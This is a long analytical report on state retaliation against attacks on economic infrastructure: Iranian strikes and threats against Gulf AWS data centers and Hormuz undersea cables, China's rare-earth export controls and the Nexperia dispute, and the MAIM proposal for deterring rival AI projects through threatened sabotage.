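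Saudi Arabia restored production within about two weeks of the 2019 attack on the Abqaiq oil plant. The data centers have proved much harder to restore. But the loss barely affected Amazon as a whole. AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter, a record pace, and Amazon plans $220 billion of capital spending this year. Customers who moved their work to another AWS region remained AWS customers. Gulf banks and their depositors suffered more than anyone in Washington, so V, the harm felt by the attacker's leaders, was small.

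### The claim that AWS was serving the American military

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. They said they had singled out the Bahrain site because AWS ran American military work there. AWS declined to comment.

The Guards' statements are not very consistent. The Guards also told state media that the attacks were meant to identify what role the facilities played in supporting enemy forces, which suggests that they did not already know. Their claim about Bahrain also does not explain the direct hits in the Emirates. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using the buildings it hit.

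AWS works for the American military. It hosts the Maven Smart System, military software built by Palantir, and shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. But Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told the news site DefenseScoop that the Pentagon keeps its more sensitive cloud data in U.S.-only facilities. He acknowledged that the strikes might have affected contractors' data and other non-operational material. The public evidence does not show that the damaged buildings were used for military work.

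### How American AI projects became declared targets

After the first strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published the Guards' list of "legitimate targets," which included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. On March 31 the Guards named 18 companies and said they would attack them starting the next day. According to Capacity (2026), the Guards accused the companies of helping to plan and monitor American strikes. G42, an Emirati AI firm, appeared to be the only non-American company among the 18.

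On April 2 Iran claimed to have struck an Oracle data center in Dubai, but local authorities denied that anything had happened, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Iran also released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt AI data center whose backers include OpenAI, Nvidia and Oracle. Tom's Hardware puts its cost at $30 billion. *Iran Signals Potential Strikes on 'Stargate' AI Data Centres Amid Escalating Tensions* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that Iran promised to respond in kind if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure. The ceasefire began on April 8, and Iran apparently never attacked the site.

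The threats resumed in October, after the peace talks had stalled. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, called the latest American response to Iran's peace proposal "insufficient." He warned that Iran could attack the region's cables, data centers and AI facilities if the war flared up again, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026).

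Rezaei went further in an interview with CNN at the end of November, saying that such attacks could set off the "greatest economic crisis of the century." In *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, Cook (2026) quotes him as saying that "the heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet."

That is a great exaggeration. Stephen (2026), in *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare*, notes that Rezaei offered no evidence and that the International Energy Agency expects the United States itself to have about half of the world's data center market by 2030. Still, American technology companies have driven much of US stock market growth. An attack that destroyed little of the world's computing capacity could do wider harm if it frightened investors, though there is no sign that the AWS strikes did so.

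Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that Tehran wants Gulf governments and corporate executives to press Trump over the risks to their investments. Stargate is more useful to Iran for that purpose intact than ruined, as the Gulf's power plants were in July. The damage to AWS makes the threat believable. But Al-Monitor's *From Hormuz to data centers* (2026) points out that Iran has to convince its opponents that another war would be too damaging, without provoking one.

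### Whether a commercial cloud is a lawful target

The laws of war classify every object, including one with both civilian and military uses, as either a military objective or a civilian object. The test for deciding which appears in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but governments widely accept the test as binding on every state.

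Like the Gulf's refineries, a data center is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Even then, the proportionality rule requires commanders to call off the strike if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with that advantage. They must also do everything feasible to verify what they are about to hit.

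This test applies to each building separately, but Iran's lists named whole companies. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Express Tribune (2026) that Tehran sees a company serving both the Pentagon and a Dubai bank as one target. Under the law, however, Amazon's work for the Pentagon in Virginia does not make its buildings in Dubai military objectives.

Iran would need to know what a particular data center was doing, which is very hard to find out when it is part of a commercial cloud. RUSI notes that the big providers do not publish lists of their clients or of where those clients keep their data. Computing work can also move between buildings and countries almost without interruption. This also weakens the case that a strike would bring a military advantage, because an army with a copy of its software elsewhere may lose very little when one site is destroyed.

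The civilian harm is easier to foresee. Even a strike that kills nobody can stop payments, destroy records and disrupt other essential services. RUSI concludes that American or Israeli military use of the buildings would not necessarily have justified that harm. It adds that American and Israeli attacks on Iran's own digital infrastructure do not excuse Iran's strikes. If the Guards really attacked to learn what the buildings were for, they had not made the checks the law requires before a strike.

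The answer could be different for a large AI data center. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, describes a facility that trains battlefield AI or runs military logistics as legally ambiguous. A building used entirely for such work would probably meet the first condition, and there would be fewer civilian users to weigh against the military advantage of striking it. An unfinished site is a harder case because Iran would have to justify a strike by the site's intended purpose. A firm plan to train military models there would strengthen Iran's argument considerably, but a general suspicion that AI might one day help an army would not.

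### From cable fees to plans for cutting cables

The Gulf's data centers depend on fiber-optic cables to reach customers abroad, and some of those cables run along the seabed through the Strait of Hormuz. Iran first tried to make money from them, and on May 9 its military spokesman said the government would "impose fees on internet cables," The National (2026) reported. Tasnim proposed charging the cables' owners for transit, offering to maintain the cables, and making Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon follow Iranian regulations, according to Euronews' *Iran eyes fees on Hormuz internet cables*. A member of parliament put the possible revenue at up to $15 billion. That is at least three times the cable industry's annual worldwide investment, which Scientific American's *Iran's cable threats expose the aging fleet that fixes the Internet* puts at $4 billion to $5 billion.

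Iran had less power over cables than over ships. A tanker has to sail past the Iranian coast on every voyage, and its owner can decide each time whether to pay. The cables are already in place and run through Oman's side of the strait, a route that *Navigating Hostile Waters* (Mauldin, 2026) attributes to long-standing problems with Iran. Iran could collect a fee only by threatening to damage the cables or stop repairs. Experts interviewed for Alhurra's *Iran's New Threat in Hormuz* thought Gulf states were unlikely to pay, because a first payment could give Iran lasting leverage over systems their banks and governments rely on.

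By October, Iran was threatening to cut the cables. Two Iranian security officials told Reuters that Tehran had detailed plans to do so if the United States and Israel attacked again, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026). One said Iran would also try to prevent repairs. They did not say how or exactly where Iran would strike. Two days earlier, a senior Guards official had said that Iran could target seven major cables beneath the strait, although the industry counted five active cables in May.

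### How much traffic depends on the strait

Undersea cables carry about 99 percent of the world's internet traffic. But those running through the Strait of Hormuz account for less than 1 percent of international bandwidth, according to Mauldin, research director at TeleGeography, which tracks the industry.

According to Mauldin, the cables between Europe and Asia run through the Red Sea and come no closer than about 900 miles to the Strait of Hormuz. This contradicts some early warnings about the threat to those cables. The maritime data company Windward said that Alcatel Submarine Networks, one of the largest cable installers, had paused repairs in the region, and that this endangered "the primary remaining data link between Europe and Asia." The Red Sea is the more valuable target, since its cables account for about 3 percent of global international demand and 10 percent of the traffic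 between world regions. Iran has not publicly threatened the cables there, but its Houthi allies are well placed to reach them.

When a cable breaks, operators send its traffic along other routes. Every Arab state that uses the strait has at least one.

| Country | Main routes that avoid the strait |
|---|---|
| Bahrain and Qatar | Overland through Saudi Arabia |
| Kuwait | Overland through Saudi Arabia and Iraq |
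| United Arab Emirates | Undersea cables landing at Fujairah, outside the strait; overland links |
| Saudi Arabia | Undersea cables landing on the Red Sea coast |

These routes may not have enough spare capacity to carry everything, so users in Kuwait or Bahrain could find banking and cloud services slow or unreliable. The disruption would barely affect the original attackers. Israel's links run through the Mediterranean, according to Ynet's *Iran plans to cut Gulf internet cables and block repairs* (2026), so cutting the cables would mostly be another way to pressure partner states.

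### Why peacetime repair statistics are only partly reassuring

Industry figures in the International Cable Protection Committee's *Media Enquiries & Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) show 150 to 200 undersea cable faults a year. Accidents, mainly with fishing gear and anchors, cause 70 to 80 percent of them, while deliberate damage, including theft and vandalism, causes less than 1 percent. The committee believes there has been no verified case of sabotage by a state since the Second World War. Most faults do not interrupt service. When two Baltic cables broke in November 2024, amid much talk of sabotage, traffic continued without interruption and ships repaired both within two weeks.

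These figures are a good reason not to blame Iran for the next broken cable without evidence. They are much less useful for predicting what would happen if Iran carried out its plan. Like the availability zones, the cable network copes well with single failures, but Iran would be trying to cause several at once. The cables lie close together in the strait, so a ship dragging its anchor could damage more than one. Unlike fishing boats that break cables by accident, Iran would then try to keep repair ships away.

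The Red Sea is a better comparison. In 2024 a ship damaged by the Houthis dragged its anchor for two weeks before sinking, breaking three cables. The repairs took six months. Another incident in September 2025 damaged four cables. Crews needed five months to repair three of them, and the fourth was still out of service in March 2026.

Most of the delay in repairing a cable comes from getting a ship safely into position. The crew first needs permission to enter a country's waters, which can take a month or more. It then finds the break, lifts the cable, splices in a new section, tests it and lowers it again. The ship may have to stay in one place for days, which makes it an easy target. Only about 60 ships in the world lay or maintain cables, and fewer than 20 of them only do repairs. In March just one repair ship was inside the Gulf. If it needed two weeks for each job, five broken cables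 would take ten weeks to fix even in peacetime. The German Marshall Fund's *Stuck in Hostile Waters* warns that mines and unexploded debris would continue to slow repairs after the war.

Iran has reason to hesitate before cutting cables in the strait, because two of the region's cables land in Iran and a dragged anchor might cut those too. Mike Constable, a cable consultant, told Scientific American that the stations where cables come ashore are more vulnerable, because drones can hit them without necessarily harming Iran's own connections. But repair crews could reach a damaged station without a ship.

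### The effect on Gulf AI projects

Soliman, of the Middle East Institute, argued in May that the strikes had not scared off investors. The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were together planning 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI computing. They still had cheap energy, long-term government funding and nearby customers in South Asia. Those customers get a response from the Gulf in 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the eastern United States. The American investor Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar would go ahead. The Emirati ambassador in Washington said his country was "doubling down" on American technology.

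This is decent evidence that governments did not abandon their plans in the first months. But officials trying to attract investors would have said much the same whatever they privately feared, and Soliman reports that some American companies were waiting to see what happened. He was also writing before the fighting resumed in July and before AWS declared some data permanently lost. He cites Taiwan as a place whose chip industry grew under constant threat, but its factories have never been bombed.

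Iran's threat is also weaker because Gulf governments often supply the capital for these projects, which greatly reduces the risk to American companies. If Iran destroyed such a data center, much of the loss would fall on a Gulf state's investment fund instead of the American families Rezaei mentioned.

The clearest setback so far is to new cables. Work on several Red Sea systems was already on hold, and SeaMeWe-6, which was to avoid the Red Sea by crossing the Gulf and Saudi Arabia, now appears to face delays too. Gulf countries' plans to sell AI services abroad depend on such links. Microsoft intends to spend more than $400 million on undersea and overland connections in the Middle East by 2030.

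Insurance will probably cost more too. Winter-Levy said that every underwriter was reassessing the risk and that this would make it more expensive for the Gulf to attract business, but he gave no figures.

### Defending a data center against drones

Soliman calls the defense of AI data centers "eminently feasible." He cites figures showing that only 253 of 5,208 Iranian drones (about 5 percent) and 150 of 2,201 ballistic missiles (about 7 percent) had hit anything by May 6.

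Those rates are less reassuring for a single valuable building. If each drone has a 5 percent chance of getting through, independently of the others, 14 drones have a 51 percent chance of at least one hit, and 45 have a 90 percent chance. By these figures, Iran had launched more than 5,000 drones. One hit might not destroy a large site, but the damage to AWS shows how much harm fire, water and a loss of power can do.

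Gulf governments could give large data centers their own air defenses or rely on the national systems that protect cities and bases. Dedicated batteries would raise d, the chance of stopping an attack, at the sites with the most expensive equipment. But while interceptors are scarce, those batteries would leave less protection for refineries and desalination plants, which Iran could attack instead. Soliman recommends spreading computing capacity over several sites, with spare power and cooling at each. That would lower V at any one site, although more sites are harder to guard. The Emirates is also considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

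### No clear effect on American decisions

The strikes on AWS had no visible effect on the war. The United States kept bombing Iran for more than five weeks afterward and began its blockade less than two weeks after the threats against Stargate. The June memorandum dealt with shipping, sanctions and Iran's nuclear program.

The threats may have mattered more than the strikes, but Trump's restraint is weak evidence that the threat to AI facilities worked. In August he called off a large attack after appeals from Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar, the three Gulf states with the biggest AI plans. At that time Iran was threatening to black out the region, which would have shut down far more than data centers. Rezaei's later threats applied only if the United States resumed a major campaign. By early December it had not, though it was sending more forces and maintaining the blockade. Trump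 also had to consider oil prices and an unpopular war, and he had hopes for the blockade.

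## China's export controls of 2025 as retaliation in another sector

In the spring of 2025, China responded to American tariffs by withholding export licenses for a few metals and the magnets that contain them. This held up car production in the United States, Europe and Japan without the use of force, whereas Iran had to damage Amazon's buildings to disrupt Amazon's customers. In October, China responded to new American export restrictions with much wider controls. In this report's terms, the United States was the attacker and China the retaliator, though the dispute was years old and each government blamed the other for it.

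The metals are rare earths, a group of 17 elements. Small amounts of two of them, dysprosium and terbium, keep a magnet strong when it gets hot, which makes them hard to replace in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

### From tariffs to a truce

On April 2, 2025, President Trump announced a new 34 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Two days later China matched the tariff and began to require export licenses for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for some of the magnets made with them. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued the licensing order, *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025), which took effect immediately. The order cites national security and nonproliferation and does not mention tariffs, but given the timing, it was almost certainly retaliation.

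The United States keeps lists of foreign companies that cannot receive controlled American goods without a license, which it usually refuses. The next exchange began on September 29, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended these restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies, as BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) explains. China complained that this "Affiliates Rule" affected thousands of its companies.

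On October 9 China issued six notices covering five more rare earths, processing equipment, battery materials and superhard materials, and one of them applied to goods made outside China. The law firm Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) reports that a ministry spokesman presented them partly as a response to the American Affiliates Rule. In a later statement, MOFCOM described them as normal refinements of China's export controls, though it also listed the rule among its grievances. Six detailed notices would be hard to write in the ten days after the rule was issued, so China had probably prepared them earlier and waited for an occasion to use them.

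Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff the next day, along with controls on critical software. But he and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on October 30, and their governments agreed to suspend their newest measures for a year. China suspended the six notices on November 7, the state broadcaster CGTN reported in *Chinese commerce ministry suspends some export control measures announced on October 9* (2025). The April licensing requirement stayed in force.

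As the one-year suspensions neared their end, neither government reinstated or abandoned its measures. On November 9, 2026, China extended its suspension by only two months, to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The American notice, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), pauses the Affiliates Rule until the same day. The matching dates make each suspension security for the other, as when two states each hold a tanker captured from the other.

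China also extended until January 27 its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It kept a separate ban on sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

### How licensing works as retaliation

China's advantage lies more in processing than in mining. According to the International Energy Agency, in 2024 China mined about 60 percent of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91 percent of them and made 94 percent of the magnets. A mine in another country is therefore little help to a carmaker if the ore still has to go to China for processing.

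With such a large share, a government can do a lot of harm without banning anything. Chinese regulations give officials 45 working days, or nine weeks, to decide on a license. A manufacturer that applies on the first day with four weeks of magnets in stock could run out five weeks before the deadline, even if every official follows the rules. If customs officers question a declaration, they can hold the goods until they are satisfied. MOFCOM could therefore insist that the controls "are not export bans" while factories abroad were running out of parts.

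Licensing also lets the retaliator choose which buyers to hurt. Closing the Strait of Hormuz hurt every buyer of Gulf oil, but a licensing official can approve a German application and leave an American one unanswered. *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese magnet exports set a record in the first half of 2026 while China continued to limit shipments to the United States.

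Applicants also have to name the final user and purpose of the goods, so the ministry learns which factories depend on which parts. This gives the retaliator some evidence about V, the harm that the attacker's leaders would feel, though it reveals more about the factories than about how much a president would care if they closed.

Resale is the main weakness of a control aimed at one country. After China banned antimony exports to the United States in December 2024, unusually large amounts arrived through Thailand and Mexico. One of the October notices, MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), would have made this kind of rerouting riskier for rare earths. A foreign company would have needed Chinese permission to export certain magnets, or parts containing them, if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the item's value, which is 20 cents for a $200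 motor.

The notice also ruled out most sales to foreign military users and required case-by-case review for advanced chipmaking and for AI research with potential military uses. China borrowed much of this from American practice. The United States has long claimed authority over foreign goods with American content, and the notice used the same 50 percent ownership test as the Affiliates Rule.

The suspension began about three weeks before the provisions on foreign-made goods were due to take effect on December 1, 2025, so China never had to show that it could police sales between, say, a Malaysian factory and a German one. It could not have inspected every motor, but many companies would probably have obeyed for fear of losing their own supplies.

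### Idle factories and a very small export trade

China exported 1,238 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in May 2025, about three-quarters less than a year earlier, and only 46 tonnes went to the United States. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week that month. Suzuki stopped making the Swift in Japan, and several European parts suppliers shut production lines. In Europe, the price of dysprosium roughly tripled within a month of the April announcement, to about $850 a kilogram, and terbium rose from $965 to $3,000.

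Shipments recovered after American and Chinese officials met in London in June 2025. MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) reports that the United States received 512 tonnes of magnets in August 2026, 13 percent less than a year earlier but 11 times as much as in May 2025. A decline of that size could reflect slower licensing or weaker demand.

The retaliation cost China very little. Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026) puts rare-earth exports, excluding finished magnets, at $82 million in October 2026. That was about 0.02 percent of all Chinese exports that month, so losing the entire trade would have barely reduced the total.

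Japan became a target in January 2026, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. Magnet shipments to Japan fell to 111 tonnes in July, 52 percent less than a year earlier, according to News On Japan's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July*. In August they were down 17 percent, but exports of unwrought tungsten were down 95 percent, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). China had also sent Japan no tungsten carbide, which manufacturers use in cutting tools, for six months. Magnet orders vary from month to month, so the tungsten figures are better evidence of deliberate pressure.

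### The fight over Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, which cost a few cents each and go into almost every car. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on one of the American lists since December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule automatically covered Nexperia.

On September 30, 2025, the day after Washington announced the rule, the Dutch economy minister used a Cold War law to give himself the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. He said he feared that the company's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court then suspended Zhang and placed Wingtech's shares under outside management.

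On October 4, China barred Nexperia's Chinese factories from exporting. The company made most of its silicon wafers in Europe but sent many of them to China for cutting and packaging. About 70 percent of its shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). By the end of October, Honda had halted a plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. Bosch, the German parts maker, reduced some workers' hours. Honda later estimated that the chip shortage would cost it 150 billion yen, or about $1 billion, in operating profit.

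It is debatable whether the Netherlands was an attacker or only a partner state. According to the research firm Trivium China (2025), China's commerce ministry said Dutch court records proved that the American rule had already harmed Chinese companies abroad. The records did show that American officials told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to win an exemption. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure, and its stated worry about Zhang would have been a reason to act even without the rule.

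China agreed to resume the exports in its deal with Washington, and in early November it began exempting chips for civilian use. On November 19 the Dutch minister suspended his order as a gesture of goodwill, but the court's measures stayed in place, so Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia. Chips remained scarce because Nexperia's European managers had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in late October, in a dispute over payment and control.

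The two halves of the company have since become rivals. The Chinese side has found other sources of wafers and rebuilt its supply chain. In September 2026 Wingtech sought 8 billion yuan in damages from Nexperia and others, according to China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). A court in Dongguan froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle* (2026). Nexperia then sued Wingtech and three others for $2 billion, accusing them of setting up a competing supply chain, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026).

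China could lift its export block quickly, but it could not reunite Nexperia. In mid-November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to interfere, and the court-appointed officials who oversee Nexperia plan to ask investors about buying a stake. Wingtech says these officials proposed splitting off the Chinese operations, but they deny planning to divide the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech's shares have lost more than 70 percent of their value this year (Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026)).

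### Whether the pressure worked

*President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), the White House's account of the 2025 deal, lists what Washington and Beijing promised. The Dutch decision came later that month.

| Government | Gave up or suspended in November 2025 | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Affiliates Rule; port fees on Chinese ships; 10 percentage points of tariffs linked to fentanyl | Older restrictions on advanced chips; most other tariffs |
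| Netherlands | The minister's order over Nexperia | The court's measures, which the government did not control |
| China | October controls; retaliatory tariffs; investigations of American chip companies; the block on Nexperia's exports | April licensing; ban on sales to American military users |

China also promised to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year through 2028 and to restrict the export of fentanyl ingredients. The soybean figure is close to what China bought before the trade war, and most of its other concessions reversed its own retaliation. The United States likewise mainly shelved measures that were only weeks old.

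The Affiliates Rule is the best evidence that China's pressure worked. BIS had introduced it to close what it called a "significant loophole" in national security controls, and Washington suspended it within six weeks. The United States had made an earlier concession in July 2025, when it reversed a three-month-old ban on selling Nvidia's H20 AI chip to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked that decision to the agreement on magnets, but Nvidia had also lobbied hard against the ban, so China's pressure was probably not the only reason.

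China also gave up less than the White House said it would, so it won concessions while keeping much of its leverage. In its summary, the White House promised the "de facto removal" of controls imposed since 2023, but exporters still needed licenses under the April rules in December 2026, according to the blog Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Trump and Xi made no headway on the mineral restrictions when they met in September 2026, Fulco reported in *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit*.

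That leverage did not stop Washington from adding new controls. On November 15, 2026, six days after both governments extended the truce, BIS (2026) announced limits on remote access to advanced AI chips through data centers in third countries. Nine days later, China still extended its suspension on gallium and the other metals. The threat seems to have been strong enough to get particular measures suspended, but China seems to have considered it too harmful to itself, or too useful in the wider talks, to carry out over every new restriction.

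In the Nexperia case, Chinese pressure helped persuade the Dutch minister to suspend his order, but it did not achieve Wingtech's main goal, the return of its shares. That decision belonged to an independent court, which the government could not direct.

### The cost of teaching buyers to look elsewhere

Each use of the controls gives buyers a reason to fund other suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, the American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for its main product, nearly twice the market price. The company planned to raise its magnet capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year, with a new plant due to start up in 2028. In August the United States imported magnets directly from China at a rate of about 6,100 tonnes a year. Many more arrive inside finished motors and electronics, and a magnet factory still needs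 a source of dysprosium and terbium.

Japan's experience shows how slow it can be to reduce dependence on Chinese rare earths. China held back rare earths from Japan in 2010 during a dispute over a fishing boat's collision with Japanese patrol ships. Japan then helped finance Lynas, an Australian mining company, and cut its dependence from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. Sixteen years after the dispute, Japan is still vulnerable, especially for the heavier elements.

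China's leverage will probably shrink slowly, because new refineries are expensive and China can lower its prices to drive them out of business unless governments guarantee them a minimum price. But a government that expects to have less leverage in five years has some reason to use it now.

### How far trade retaliation could answer a physical attack

The American measures of 2025 were easy to undo. An official could suspend the Affiliates Rule with a short notice, and China could offer something equally reversible in return. If an air strike has destroyed a factory and killed its engineers, the attacker can't restore what was lost. The retaliator could still demand compensation or a promise not to attack again, but the two sides would find it harder to agree on an amount, and the promise might be unreliable. Iran had the same problem when it seized the *MSC Aries* after the strike on its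 consulate.

Trade retaliation also works slowly. More than two months passed between the April notice and the London talks, and large stockpiles would have lengthened the delay. Export controls could not have interrupted an attack like the one that killed Iran's supreme leader on the first day of the 2026 war, though they could punish the attacker afterward and perhaps discourage another attack.

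A ban aimed at military buyers could do more in a long war, because missiles and aircraft contain rare-earth magnets. It could delay replacement weapons but would not disable any the attacker already had. The delay would matter most to a country using up interceptors as fast as the United States and its Gulf partners have this year. Existing stocks and parts already in the supply chain would postpone the effect by months.

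A retaliating government has good reasons to withhold export licenses rather than fire missiles. Withholding licenses is unlikely to kill anyone, so it gives the attacker a weaker excuse to strike again, and officials can tighten or relax the pressure from week to week. But a government whose citizens have died may consider a delayed shipment of magnets far too mild, and its public may not notice the delay. Such a government would probably use trade retaliation alongside force, or as a first step while it decided what else to do.

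A physical attack would also remove much of the restraint that China showed in 2025. China wanted to keep selling to the United States, so it had reason to require export licenses instead of banning exports outright, and to suspend its widest controls when offered a deal. If a war had already cut off that trade, a total embargo would add little to China's losses. After an American strike on a Chinese AI project, Beijing could restore its suspended rules on chipmaking and AI research within a day. Once it had imposed a full embargo, though, it could influence Washington only by offering to lift the embargo.

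## Proposals to deter AI projects by threat of attack, and the reply they expect

Researchers have debated attacks on Chinese or American AI projects in earnest since March 2025, when Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They predicted that great powers would threaten to disable any AI project that might let a rival dominate them. An attack on another state's AI project, or AI strike, could use sabotage, cyber means or force. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argued that governments could make it stable.

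The debate has mostly been about whether strikes on AI projects would work and what should trigger them, and much less about how the state that was hit would respond.

### Why a state might strike, and how far it could go

MAIM is meant to address superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental work. If only one state had it, that state might develop weapons its rivals could not match, perhaps including a way to disable their nuclear forces. If the state lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes a nation close to superintelligence as a national security emergency for its rivals, which might threaten sabotage to avoid losing power.

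The proposals mainly aim to deter an "intelligence recursion," in which many AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act. They also consider AI projects easy to damage because the largest data centers give off too much heat to be easily built underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

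The proposal ranks the possible measures by severity, so that a state can start with mild ones and give its rival a chance to stop.

| Step | Example | Confined to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Learning how far a rival's project has come | Yes |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly degrading a training run | Yes |
| Open cyberattack | Shutting down a data center's systems | Yes |
| Physical attack | Destroying data centers or their power supply | Mostly |
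| Broader hostilities | Threatening assets unrelated to AI | No |

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that the last step changes the kind of deterrence. Sabotaging an AI project is deterrence by denial, because it makes the project fail, while threatening a rival's other assets is deterrence by punishment. Such a threat is also horizontal escalation, which the attacker would have started. A government whose ports were threatened because of its AI research would have little reason to confine its response to AI.

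Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* reviews the debate over deterring artificial superintelligence (ASI) as it stood in December 2025. His own list of possible attacks includes assassinations of leading researchers and ends with nuclear explosions high above the United States that would destroy electronics across much of the country. He adds that a state could apply pressure through sanctions, export controls and proxy wars.

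### What MAIM assumes about the reply

Formally, MAIM requires no assumption about how a state would reply to an attack. Nuclear deterrence works because each side could retaliate after being hit, but Hendrycks and Khoja write that "MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation." Under MAIM, a state gives up a dangerous project because it expects a rival to wreck it. Hendrycks and Khoja are responding to Wildeford and Delaney. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* had objected that retaliating and identifying an attacker would be less reliable than they are with nuclear weapons.

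This answer defends the claim that the threat of sabotage can deter. Whether a conflict stays small after the sabotage is a separate question, and it depends heavily on how the target replies. Hendrycks and Khoja consider a rival that keeps racing toward superintelligence whatever others do. In their account, the others sabotage it more and more severely, and it spends heavily on protecting its project but never retaliates. If it still refuses to negotiate, the others have proof of its hostile intentions and can consider "sober next steps."

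Delaney turns the unstated assumption into an explicit premise. For simplicity he makes China the attacker and the United States the leader in AI, and he gives rough probabilities for three claims:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (70 percent).
- If so, Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
- If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

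Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM slows AI development as predicted. They also imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. The chance of retaliation may differ from this. The United States could refuse to back down by moving its research to hardened underground sites without striking anyone. It could also retaliate first and negotiate afterward, as Iran did in June 2025.

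The two sides would probably also disagree about who started the conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defense. A government whose data centers had been attacked would be unlikely to agree. If each government thinks it is the one retaliating, neither will accept the other's latest strike as the end of the exchange.

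### Remote sites and agreed ladders

MAIM's supporters want to limit the conflict partly through where and how states build data centers. Delaney lists several such measures, drawn mainly from *Superintelligence Strategy*. States would put data centers in remote places, away from important military and civilian infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also stop short of the best possible cybersecurity, because a rival that can watch a project and disrupt it by cyberattack has less need to use missiles.

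American restraint after the 2019 attack on the Saudi oil plants suggests that avoiding deaths helps limit retaliation. Putting data centers in remote places does less to limit the economic harm of an attack, because customers lose their services wherever the data center is. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack may seem more escalatory than the attacker intended.

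The second safeguard is the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss in advance which AI activities would provoke sabotage and how they would respond to specific developments. A state that knew the ladder could recognize a cyberattack on a training run as a limited warning rather than the start of a general war. If talks failed, the rival would learn from early sabotage that it had crossed a line.

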